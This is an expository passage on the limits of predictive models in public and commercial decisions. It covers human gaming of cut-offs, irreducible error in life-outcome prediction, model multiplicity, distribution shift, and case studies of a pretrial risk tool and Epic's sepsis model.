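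Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call this error over-defence. They draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than gains, judge results against a personal reference point and exaggerate small chances. In their main tests, losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. If applicants to the college felt the loss from adding each point that strongly, they would add at most 4.4 points, and a cut-off of 70 would shut out qualified people with true scores below about 65.6. The opposite error, under-defence, occurs when people game the rule more than a calculating person would. An applicant with a true score of 57 might give up 1.3 for a place worth 1 because she dreads rejection.

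Lv and colleagues compared a model designed for people who calculate perfectly with one designed for people who have these biases. On a standard set of census records, the first was 78.5% accurate when simulated people calculated perfectly and 72.4% accurate when they didn't. The second was 75.3% and 81.5% accurate in the same two cases. Which model is better therefore depends on which assumption about people is right. The study can't show which is right, because it simulated the biased responses using the same kinds of bias that the second model was designed for. Designers need observations of real responses, like those from Kenya.

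### Signs of gaming in the records

One sign that people are changing their inputs is a cluster of people who just qualify. Someone who spends effort or money to raise a score has no reason to raise it more than necessary, so in the theory of Milli and colleagues people move exactly to the cut-off. At a college with a cut-off of 70, everyone with a true score between 60 and 70 would show a score of 70, and no one would show a score just below it. Real people aim less precisely, so the cluster spreads over the scores just above the cut-off. In Colombia, where low scores brought benefits, the cluster was just below the cut-off. Camacho and Conover found that a sharp break in the distribution appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold around the time that officials received the formula.

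A cluster shows that somebody is responding to the cut-off, but not that the decisions are wrong. With a cut-off of 60, the clustered applicants have true scores between 50 and 60 and will do worse than their visible score suggests. With a cut-off of 70, they are all qualified. If they had studied to reach the cut-off, they would do as well as anyone else with that score. The organisation can distinguish these cases by comparing the applicants' later results with those of people who had the same score before the rule became known.

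If people know which answers help them but not where the cut-off is, their scores will not cluster near it. Björkegren and colleagues cite an Indonesian study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to seem poorer. An agency can detect this kind of gaming only by checking the answers against another source, such as home visits or sales records.

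## How much can data about a person's past say about that person's future?

Even with honest applicants, complete records and the right target, a lender may be unable to tell who will default. If 8 of 100 borrowers with identical records default, nothing in the records distinguishes those 8 from the other 92. The best possible rule gives all 100 a score of 8%, which is wrong to some degree for every borrower because each one either defaults or repays. The error that remains even with the best possible rule for the given features is called irreducible error.

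### Two kinds of error

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides a rule's average squared error into two parts. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people with identical features. Learning error is the average squared gap between the rule's score and the true average outcome for people with those features.

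For the 100 borrowers, the irreducible error is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. A badly fitted model that scored them all at 12% would add a learning error of (0.12 − 0.08)² = 0.0016. Correcting the model would remove only about 2% of its total error.

More past cases or a better formula can reduce only the learning error. The irreducible error comes partly from chance and partly from facts that somebody could have recorded. To reduce it, the lender has to change the task, for example by predicting less far ahead or recording more facts. Suppose that 50 of the borrowers have steady jobs and default at a rate of 2%, while the other 50 don't and default at a rate of 14%. Once the lender records who has a steady job, the irreducible error falls to 0.0700.

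Researchers often express such an improvement as R-squared, the proportion by which a model reduces the average squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. R-squared is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than the average, and it can be negative on new cases if the model does worse than the average. Knowing who has a steady job reduces the error from 0.0736 to 0.0700, an R-squared of about 0.05.

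### Rare outcomes

Weak signals cause the most trouble when the outcome is rare. Suppose a welfare agency tests 10,000 people, of whom 2% commit fraud. The test catches 80% of those who commit fraud and clears 90% of everyone else.

| | Commit fraud | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Cleared | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged people are guilty, so about six out of seven are innocent. This happens because the innocent outnumber the guilty by 49 to 1, so 10% of the innocent is more people than 80% of the guilty. The flag is still informative, since it raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 14%.

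Even if the test caught all 200 guilty people, their share of those flagged would rise only to 17%. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the test would have to clear 98.4% of the innocent while still catching 80% of the guilty. The same arithmetic applies to hospital alarms for rare conditions such as sepsis.

The test's overall accuracy is misleading. It classifies 89.8% of people correctly, but flagging nobody would classify 98% correctly.

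### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, to test how well researchers could predict teenagers' lives from detailed records of their childhoods (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The records came from a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The 160 teams received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, collected through interviews, home visits and tests between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. The teams had to predict these outcomes for other families.

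The best R-squared was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an R-squared of 0.2 reduces the typical (root mean squared) error by only about 11%. A benchmark model with four features did nearly as well as the winners and better than many other entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, along with an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

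The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Combining the predictions brought no substantial improvement. Every team did badly on the same few families, usually those with unusual outcomes, such as a child's very high or very low grades.

This pattern suggests that the choice of technique was not the main problem. It doesn't rule out learning error, because every team learned from the same set of about 2,121 families, which is very few for 12,942 features. The results also cover only six outcomes, over a gap of six years, for children in large cities whose parents were mostly unmarried.

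### Where the unpredictability comes from

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many families whose children had grades far above or below the winning model's prediction. The interviews pointed to three sources of irreducible error.

1. Some events happened after the researchers had collected the features. One girl, whom the study calls Bella, had a stable early childhood. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and she eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles had a grade average of 1.75 out of 4, against a prediction of 3.15. That term he had been attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered.
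2. Some facts existed earlier but the survey did not ask about them. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04). When she was small and her home life was risky, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents' address had got her into a better school.
3. The survey measured some facts too crudely. Hennessey said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In fact the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

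These accounts are plausible, but the families gave them after the fact. Other children may have lost a father without their grades falling. The interviews therefore identify kinds of missing information without measuring how much each contributes. They also did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

Lundberg and colleagues also explain why "more data" is an ambiguous remedy.

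| What the developer adds | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More people | Stays the same | Falls |
| More facts about each person | Falls if the facts are relevant | May rise |
| Both | Falls if the facts are relevant | Depends on whether there are enough extra people |

Extra facts can increase the learning error because the computer has more weights to estimate. A model with one weight for each of 1,000 facts and one for each pair of facts has 500,500 weights. Data from a few thousand families isn't enough to estimate that many weights precisely.

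### Hundreds of outcomes from the same survey

Models trained on the same survey also predicted poorly when tested on many more than six outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from honours courses to how often the teenager ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best on one part of the data and scored it on another. The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone.

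They then compared each chosen model with a model that used only one feature, which a computer picked for its correlation with the outcome. The median gain in R-squared was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median R-squared was 0.35, but the median gain was only 0.06. For 31% of outcomes, the one-feature model did better.

The most predictable outcomes included the parents' marriage (0.63), the teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, a model with only two features, the child's sex and the child's height relative to other children at age nine, matched the complex model's 0.62. Height had seemed to be an exception to the rule that complex models add little because the researchers first compared the complex model with one that used only the child's sex. That model left out earlier height, an obvious predictor, and reached only 0.33.

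Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods from common software libraries. They did not test newer ones such as TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many different tables of data. Their results come from only half of the sample, because they are keeping the other half for a final check. Agencies often predict weeks or months ahead instead of six years, which should be easier, and have records on more people, but often fewer useful facts about each. They also have to predict a later period than the one their data cover, which should be harder.

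### The Dutch births challenge

A Dutch competition largely removed the shortage of cases. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset came from a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other came from government registers and covered the incomes, education, homes and relatives of everyone in the age group, about six million people.

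The organisers scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 for perfect predictions and low if either precision or recall is low. The fraud test, with a precision of 14% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 0.24.

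| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Precision of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| Recall of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 of a model using only stated plans for children | No data on plans | 0.64 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

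The winning model in each part combined many decision trees, a well-established method. Two teams tried more advanced methods on the registers. One fine-tuned a large language model on life histories written out as text, and the other trained a transformer, a similar type of network, on sequences of life events. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the winner's 0.59.

F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, so the two columns are not directly comparable. When the organisers gave the survey data the same share of births as the registers, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63. But on the same group of people, the register model made larger errors than the survey model. Asking roughly a thousand people whether they planned to have children was at least as useful for predicting births as having the official records of four million. Only 38% of the entries that used the survey data beat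 the model that used stated plans alone.

The ceiling comes from a simulation in which Sivak and colleagues created imaginary people, each with an age, a relationship status and a wish to have a child or not. Couples who wanted a child tried every month. The simulation determined at random when they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth, using rates from medical research. A few other couples had a child because contraception failed. The researchers scored a model that was given each person's age, relationship status and wishes. The range in the table reflects different assumptions about the share of births that result from failed contraception, from 1% to 17%.

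The true ceiling could be lower, because the simulation assumes that people keep the same wishes for three years and act on them, and it leaves out chance events in health, work and relationships. It could also be higher, because some of the biological differences that the simulation treats as random may be measurable. Reaching the ceiling would require knowing people's wishes, which the registers don't record, so the best possible score from the registers alone is probably well below 0.88.

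Other results suggest that missing facts limited the register models more than too few cases did. The best one hardly improved when trained on more than about 100,000 people, and the top five all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. But the competition had no medical records or genetic data, and it ended in October 2024, so it did not test language models released since then. The survey score is also imprecise because it rests on 395 people. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.68 to 0.83.

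### Are life outcomes inherently unpredictable?

These three studies don't prove that nobody could predict such outcomes. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set two conditions for concluding that an outcome can't be predicted. The best models must come close to the best possible rule for the data, and the low scores must not be due to information missing from the data or a badly defined outcome. The Fragile Families Challenge had too few families to establish the first, and Lundberg and colleagues' interviews cast doubt on the second.

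Some outcomes are also easier to predict than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study that reached an R-squared of 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their 40s. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an R-squared of only 0.013 for age at death, using basic social and demographic facts. Most of the predicted ages fell between 76 and 82, whether people had died young or old.

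Researchers have rarely tried to measure irreducible error directly. *As good as it gets?* offers a method that works with any dataset but does not guarantee a correct estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that accuracy is very likely to be low on the data typically available, especially for young and marginalised people. Their conclusion is the relevant one for an agency deciding whether to use a tool now, because the agency has to work with the data it can get.

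### Equally accurate models that disagree

When the signal is weak, a developer can often find many models that are about equally accurate but give the same person different answers. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with 100 people in four groups of 25, defined by two yes-or-no facts. The outcome occurs only in people for whom exactly one of the facts is true. A rule that adds up points for each fact can get at most three of the groups right. Four such rules get three right, and each is wrong about a different group. All four are 75% accurate, yet any two of them disagree about 50 people, and everyone gets a wrong answer from one of the four.

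In this example, a more flexible formula would predict everyone's outcome correctly. With real data, there may be no such formula, and how much two models can disagree depends on their error rates. If they give a person opposite yes-or-no predictions, one of them must be wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed their combined errors. Two models that are each wrong about 5% of people can disagree about at most 10%, while two that are each wrong about 30% can disagree about as many as 60%.

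Marx and colleagues used records of American defendants scored by COMPAS to measure how often models with similar accuracy disagree about the same person. They found a model that was 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. Across all models within 1% of the best, 44% of people could get a different prediction depending on which model a court chose. Over eight datasets, this figure ranged from 4% to 53%.

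The entries in the Fragile Families Challenge, by contrast, closely resembled one another. The two findings are compatible because a cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into opposite decisions. If one model gives an applicant a default risk of 9.5% and another gives 10.5%, the models nearly agree, but a lender with a 10% cut-off will accept the applicant under the first model and refuse under the second. Weak features leave most scores close to the average, so when the cut-off is also near the average, many people's decisions can depend on which model is used. Even the random numbers used in training can then change the decision, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' diagnoses depended only on those numbers.

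The 44% figure is a worst case, because it includes anyone who would get a different answer from even one of the near-best models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that a large number of equally good models may agree about most people. A developer can estimate how much the models disagree without finding every such model. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models gave nearly the same estimate as a set of about two million, as long as the developer varied both the training data and the models' settings.

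An organisation that knows which people get conflicting answers from different models can disregard their scores and gather more facts about them. If human reviewers make the final decision, it can also check whether the choice of model affects what they decide. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a way to do this in college admissions, by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models supplies the score a reviewer sees. However, models that agree can still be wrong. The five best Dutch register models all missed the same 21% of parents.

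### Using weak predictions to share out scarce help

A rule that is often wrong about individuals can still be valuable over many decisions. Using steady employment to predict default among the 100 borrowers gives an R-squared of only 0.05. Yet a lender that gains 100 on each repaid loan and loses 900 on each default earns 2,000 by lending to all 100 borrowers and 4,000 by lending only to the 50 with steady jobs.

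Public agencies can benefit in the same way when they cannot help everyone. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares the benefit of better prediction with that of helping more people. For example, a school district might have 10,000 pupils and 100 places for tutoring. Tutoring raises a pupil's exam score by 5 points on average, and the gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The district's model predicts these gains with an R-squared of 0.04.

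| How the district allocates tutoring | Total gain in points |
|---|---|
| 100 places, at random | 500 |
| 100 places, by predicted gain, R-squared of 0.04 | 767 |
| 100 places, by predicted gain, R-squared of 0.08 | 877 |
| 200 places, by predicted gain, R-squared of 0.04 | 1,484 |

Even this weak model raises the total gain by about half compared with choosing at random. Doubling its R-squared adds another 110 points, while doubling the number of places adds 717. Adding places is therefore the better investment unless it costs over six times as much as improving the model.

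Perdomo defines the prediction-access ratio as the benefit of slightly wider access divided by the benefit of slightly better prediction. For gains that follow a bell curve, he finds that the ratio equals the square root of R-squared, divided by the share of people who can get help. If a model has an R-squared of 0.01 and 1% of people can get help, the ratio is 0.1/0.01 = 10. The ratio is higher when fewer people can get help, so a model can be good enough to use even though its predictions for individuals are poor.

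An agency may instead want to find the people who will be worst off, who may not be the people help would benefit most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) measures success by the share of this group that the agency finds. Consider an employment office that wants to find the 2,000 of its 10,000 jobseekers who will stay unemployed longest. The paper's formula for outcomes that follow a bell curve gives the following results for this office.

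| Model's R-squared | Jobseekers interviewed | Worst-off people found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 2,000 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | about 810 |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | about 930 |
| 0.2 | 3,000 | about 1,090 |

A model with an R-squared of 0.2 finds twice as many of the people a program is trying to reach as random choice would, but still misses more than half of them. Interviewing another 1,000 people helps more than raising the R-squared to 0.3. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that better prediction has the largest effect when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most current systems fall in between, where screening more people usually helps more. The researchers found the same pattern in the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, even though those jobseekers' outcomes do not follow the formula's assumptions.

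This argument applies to help, not punishment. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that selecting someone outside the worst-off group does no harm. An unnecessary interview with a jobseeker takes a little time, but a wrongful fraud investigation can do serious harm. If the agency in the fraud example offered its 1,140 flagged people free advice on filling in forms, the 980 who are innocent would lose little. Perdomo likewise limits his results to programmes that benefit most of the people they reach. He also assumes that the agency knows its costs and can estimate how much each person would gain, which is often harder than predicting who is at risk.

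### Comparing a model with a very simple one

The test for a weak signal is to find out how much a model adds to what the organisation could have predicted without it.

1. Give everyone the average, or for a yes-or-no outcome the more common answer, and record the error.
2. Build a model with one to four obvious features. An earlier measurement of the outcome should be among them if one exists, as the height example shows.
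3. Score the simple model, the complex model and the organisation's present method on the same people, whom the developer has kept out of the fitting.
4. Report the complex model's gain over each of the others, with its margin of error.

In the Dutch survey, the winning complex model had an F1 score of 0.76, three times the demographic model's score but only 19% higher than the score of the model using stated plans. A developer who reported only the first comparison would make the complex model look far more useful than it was.

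A small gain can mean either that the features contain little information or that the model has learned badly. To find out which, the developer can train the same model on increasing numbers of people, as Sivak and colleagues did, and try several methods. If the score stops rising and all the methods score about the same, more cases of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the organisation needs different facts about each person.

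Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to also ask whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the decision, and whether any gain in accuracy justifies the effort of building and understanding a more complex model. The gain is easier to judge when it is expressed as a number of people. For the employment office, raising the R-squared from 0.2 to 0.3 means finding about 115 more of the 2,000 jobseekers it is looking for, and the office can compare that number with the cost of hiring more interviewers.

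## Why does a rule that works in one place or year fail in another?

A score is a past rate among people with similar records, so it depends on where and when those records came from. A bank may take a model from one town to another, and a court may keep using a tool for years after the law changes. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the training data and the setting where the rule is used. The type of change determines whether an organisation can detect the shift before it sees any outcomes, and how it can repair the rule.

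### Three kinds of shift

A hypothetical lender uses a model with one feature, whether an applicant has a steady job. In the lender's home town, half of the applicants do. Borrowers with steady jobs default 2% of the time, compared with 14% for the others, so 8% default overall. The lender then opens branches in three more towns.

- In a seaside town with mostly seasonal work, only 20% of applicants have steady jobs, but each kind of borrower defaults at the same rate as at home. The scores of 2% and 14% are still right. Researchers call this covariate shift. The mix of features, *P*(*X*), has changed, but the chance of the outcome for given features, *P*(*Y*|*X*), has not.
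- In a market town, 16% of borrowers default. The defaulters resemble those at home, and so do the people who repay. This is base-rate shift, also called target shift. *P*(*Y*) has changed, but *P*(*X*|*Y*) has not. The correct scores are now about 4% and 26%.
- In a factory town, half of the applicants have steady jobs, as at home, but the factory is about to close and 20% of those with steady jobs default. The relationship between the feature and the outcome has changed, which researchers call concept shift.

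The overall default rate is higher in all three towns (11.6%, 16% and 17%) than at home, so a rise in defaults doesn't show which kind of shift has occurred.

| What changes | Do records without outcomes reveal it? | Does reweighting repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is scored | Yes | Yes, if the old data include every kind of person |
| The base rate | Partly, because the mix of features changes too | Yes, once the developer knows the new base rate |
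| How features relate to outcomes | No, if the mix of features stays the same | No |

To make its old data resemble the seaside town, the lender would count each borrower with a steady job 0.4 times (20%/50%) and every other borrower 1.6 times (80%/50%). This wouldn't change a model that already gives both kinds of borrower the right scores, but it would move a cruder model that gives everyone the same score from 8% to the correct 11.6%. For the market town, the lender would count each old default twice and each repayment about 0.91 times. For the factory town, the lender can't choose the weights without knowing the new default rates, so it needs outcomes from that town.

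### A limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often a yes-or-no rule can be wrong in a new setting. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

*e*(new) ≤ *e*(old) + ½*d* + *λ*.

Here *e* is the share of people about whom the rule is wrong. The distance *d* measures how much the features differ between the settings. Half of *d* is the largest change between the settings in how often any two rules of the same type disagree. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two settings that any single rule of this type can achieve.

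For a rule to work in a new setting, it must have a low error in the old one, the features must be similar in both (a small *d*), and a single rule must be able to work in both (a small *λ*). A developer can estimate *d* from records without outcomes, but *λ* depends on outcomes in the new setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls *λ* the "nonestimable term".

An extreme case shows why *λ* matters. Suppose two towns have the same mix of renters and homeowners, but in the first all the renters and none of the homeowners default, and in the second the reverse is true. A rule that is perfect in the first town has an old error of 0, and *d* is 0 because the features match, yet the rule is wrong about everyone in the second town. *λ* is 100% because any rule's error rates in the two towns add up to 100%.

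The limit can also be far higher than the actual error. Neither kind of borrower in the seaside town has more than a 50% chance of defaulting, so the best yes-or-no rule predicts that everyone will repay. It misjudges 8% of borrowers at home and 11.6% at the seaside, so *λ* is 19.6%. Half of *d* is 30 points, the change in the share with steady jobs. Adding these to the 8% error at home gives a limit of 57.6%, about five times the actual error of 11.6%. The theorem is more useful for showing which facts a developer lacks than for forecasting an error rate. In *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) show that the same limit applies when people cause the shift by adapting to the rule.

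The theorem also covers only errors in yes-or-no predictions and doesn't address errors in predicted probabilities. If an outcome becomes rarer, a rule that predicts it for nobody will make fewer errors, but every risk score may become far too high.

### When the outcome becomes rarer

Suppose a developer trains a model on a population in which 20% of people have the outcome, and the model gives people with a certain record a score of 30%. An agency then uses it on a population in which only 2% have the outcome. If people with the outcome have the same mix of records in both populations, and so do people without it, the correct score can be calculated in three steps using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

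1. The score's odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429, and the old base rate's odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Having this record therefore multiplies the odds by 0.429/0.25 = 1.71.
2. The new base rate's odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying by 1.71 gives 0.035.
3. As a probability, this is 0.035/1.035, or about 3.4%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose 12% of people with the outcome have this record, and 7% of people without the outcome do. In the old setting, 200 of 1,000 people have the outcome. The record appears for 24 of them and for 56 of the other 800, so 24 of the 80 people with the record, or 30%, have the outcome. In the new setting, 200 of 10,000 people have the outcome. The record appears for 24 of them and for 686 of the other 9,800, so 24 of the 710 people with the record, or 3.4%, have the outcome.

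The correction changes every score but keeps them in the same order, so the AUC stays the same and doesn't reveal the problem. But cut-offs applied to the uncorrected scores will be wrong. To act on people with a real risk of at least 30%, the agency has to set the cut-off at an uncorrected score of 84%.

The agency could try to estimate the new base rate without outcome data, using the share of people who have this record. That share falls from 8% to 7.1%, so if *r* is the new base rate, then 0.12*r* + 0.07(1 − *r*) = 0.071, which gives *r* = 2%. But the share could also fall to 7.1% because different people are being scored, and in that case a score of 30% would still be right. The estimate is also imprecise because the record is only a weak sign of the outcome. Even with 10,000 people, the standard error is about five percentage points. Checking the outcomes of 500 people chosen at random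 would reduce it to about 0.6 points.

### One pretrial tool in many courts

The Public Safety Assessment is a scoring formula used to help American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions and hoped it would work everywhere, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. In the original data, 7% of the people it flagged as being at high risk of violent crime were arrested for a violent crime while on release.

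The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compares this with Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Fewer than 1% of flagged people released there between October 2017 and December 2018 faced a new violent charge, a rate more than ten times lower. Wang and colleagues describe this as a tenfold difference in the base rate, although the figures cover only flagged people. Their description would hold if only the base rate differed, because everyone's odds would then fall by the same factor. A tenfold fall in the odds turns a 7% risk into about 0.75%.

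Rates for flagged people also vary widely elsewhere. The Harris County figure comes from *PSA Research*, in which APPR, a pretrial reform initiative, summarizes studies. The other figures come from The Appeal.

| Setting | Flagged people with a new violent arrest or charge |
|---|---|
| Original data | 7% |
| Cook County, Illinois | Under 1% |
| Kentucky | 3% |
| Harris County, Texas | 10.2% |
| New Jersey (highest risk category) | 14% |

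Base rates probably explain only part of Cook County's figure. In Harris County, flagged people were about three times as likely as others to have a new violent arrest (10.2% against 3.6%). In Cook County they were at most about twice as likely (1% against 0.5%), so the flag seems to distinguish higher-risk people less well there. Cook County also counted charges, while the original data counted arrests, and not every arrest leads to a charge.

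Selective labels could explain part of the gap, since Cook County's courts held more than half of high-risk defendants until their cases ended. But suppose the courts had released half of this group, and the released half had a violence rate of 0.7%. For the whole group to reach 7%, the jailed half would need a rate of about 13% if released, nearly 20 times as high. Selection could explain the whole gap only if judges were remarkably good at spotting dangerous people.

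The tool can still rank people about as well in one county as in another. In studies that APPR summarises, its AUC for violence was between 0.64 and 0.66 in three counties, although the rate of violent re-arrest among everyone released was 4.2% in Thurston County, Washington, 7% in Fulton County, Georgia, and 8.3% in Pierce County, Washington. The rate for everyone released in Fulton County was the same as the rate for flagged defendants in the original data.

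Judges see a flag without a percentage, so they have to learn elsewhere how likely flagged people are to commit violence. Kentucky's training materials stated that flagged people were 17 times as likely to commit violence, when the state's own figures were 3% for flagged people and 1% for all defendants. The court system told The Appeal that the "17 times" figure was a mistake. Arnold Ventures responded to criticism by noting that each court can consider local conditions when deciding how to treat each risk level. This answers the criticism only if the court knows its local rates.

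Rates also change over time. In Lucas County, Ohio, the share of released defendants who missed court fell from 30% in the three years before pretrial reforms to 24% in the four years after, according to APPR. If only the base rate changed, defendants whose old score gave them a 40% chance of missing court would now have about a 33% chance. Logan Koepke, a policy analyst, calls estimates that ignore such reforms "zombie predictions". One of his examples is text-message reminders, which can cut missed court dates by as much as 25%. Reminders may help forgetful defendants more than those who intend to flee, which would also change the relationship between features and outcomes.

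### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, sold American hospitals a model to warn early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Version 1 used the same formula at every hospital. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

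In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested version 1 on nearly 30,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.63. Version 1 missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The systematic review combined three studies with 922,754 patients or hospital visits and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

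The researchers blamed how Epic had defined its target. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model with such a target can score well by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis, especially if its inputs include treatment. When a later study tested only predictions made before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the researchers suspected some inputs encoded what clinicians already thought.

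Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the news site STAT, which found that the model's performance had also dropped over time.

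Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage and suspected infection, and replaced the weighted sum of features with a combination of decision trees. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients.

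| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis whom it flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Even after tuning, the same score meant different things in different places. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using those early scores. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the cut-off of 14 caught only about 42% of all cases there.

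Version 1, with its fixed formula, had an AUC that ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same four systems. Different base rates alone can't explain this range, because changing only the base rate leaves the AUC unchanged. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it during a long and complicated stay, which is more common at specialist hospitals.

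It is harder to tell which of Epic's changes helped. Comparing the 0.63 from 2021 with the new figures exaggerates the improvement, because the two studies defined sepsis differently. On the same patients, version 2 beat version 1 in every system, and 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. But the test used Sepsis-3, the same definition Epic had used to train version 2, so part of the gain may come from the change in what the model was trained to predict.

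Local tuning may matter less than its prominence suggests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 of a sepsis prediction model, used without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals. None of these studies compares tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, so they don't measure the benefit of tuning.

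The evidence on whether Epic dropped antibiotic orders from version 2 is indirect and inconclusive. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as predictors among the likely flaws of version 1 and say that version 2 addressed earlier concerns about method. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) still lists "medication administration" among version 2's inputs, without specifying which medicines. Version 2 does seem to rely less on doctors' suspicions, since its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

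Doctors in Wong and colleagues' study could see the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. That would make the model look more accurate. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running a locally trained version 2 of the model in nine hospitals in the northeastern United States without showing doctors its alerts. The AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits. At a cut-off that caught 82% of cases, 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. Under two other official definitions of sepsis, the figure was 6% or 7%. A rule's apparent precision can therefore change even when the hospital, the patients and the scores stay the same.

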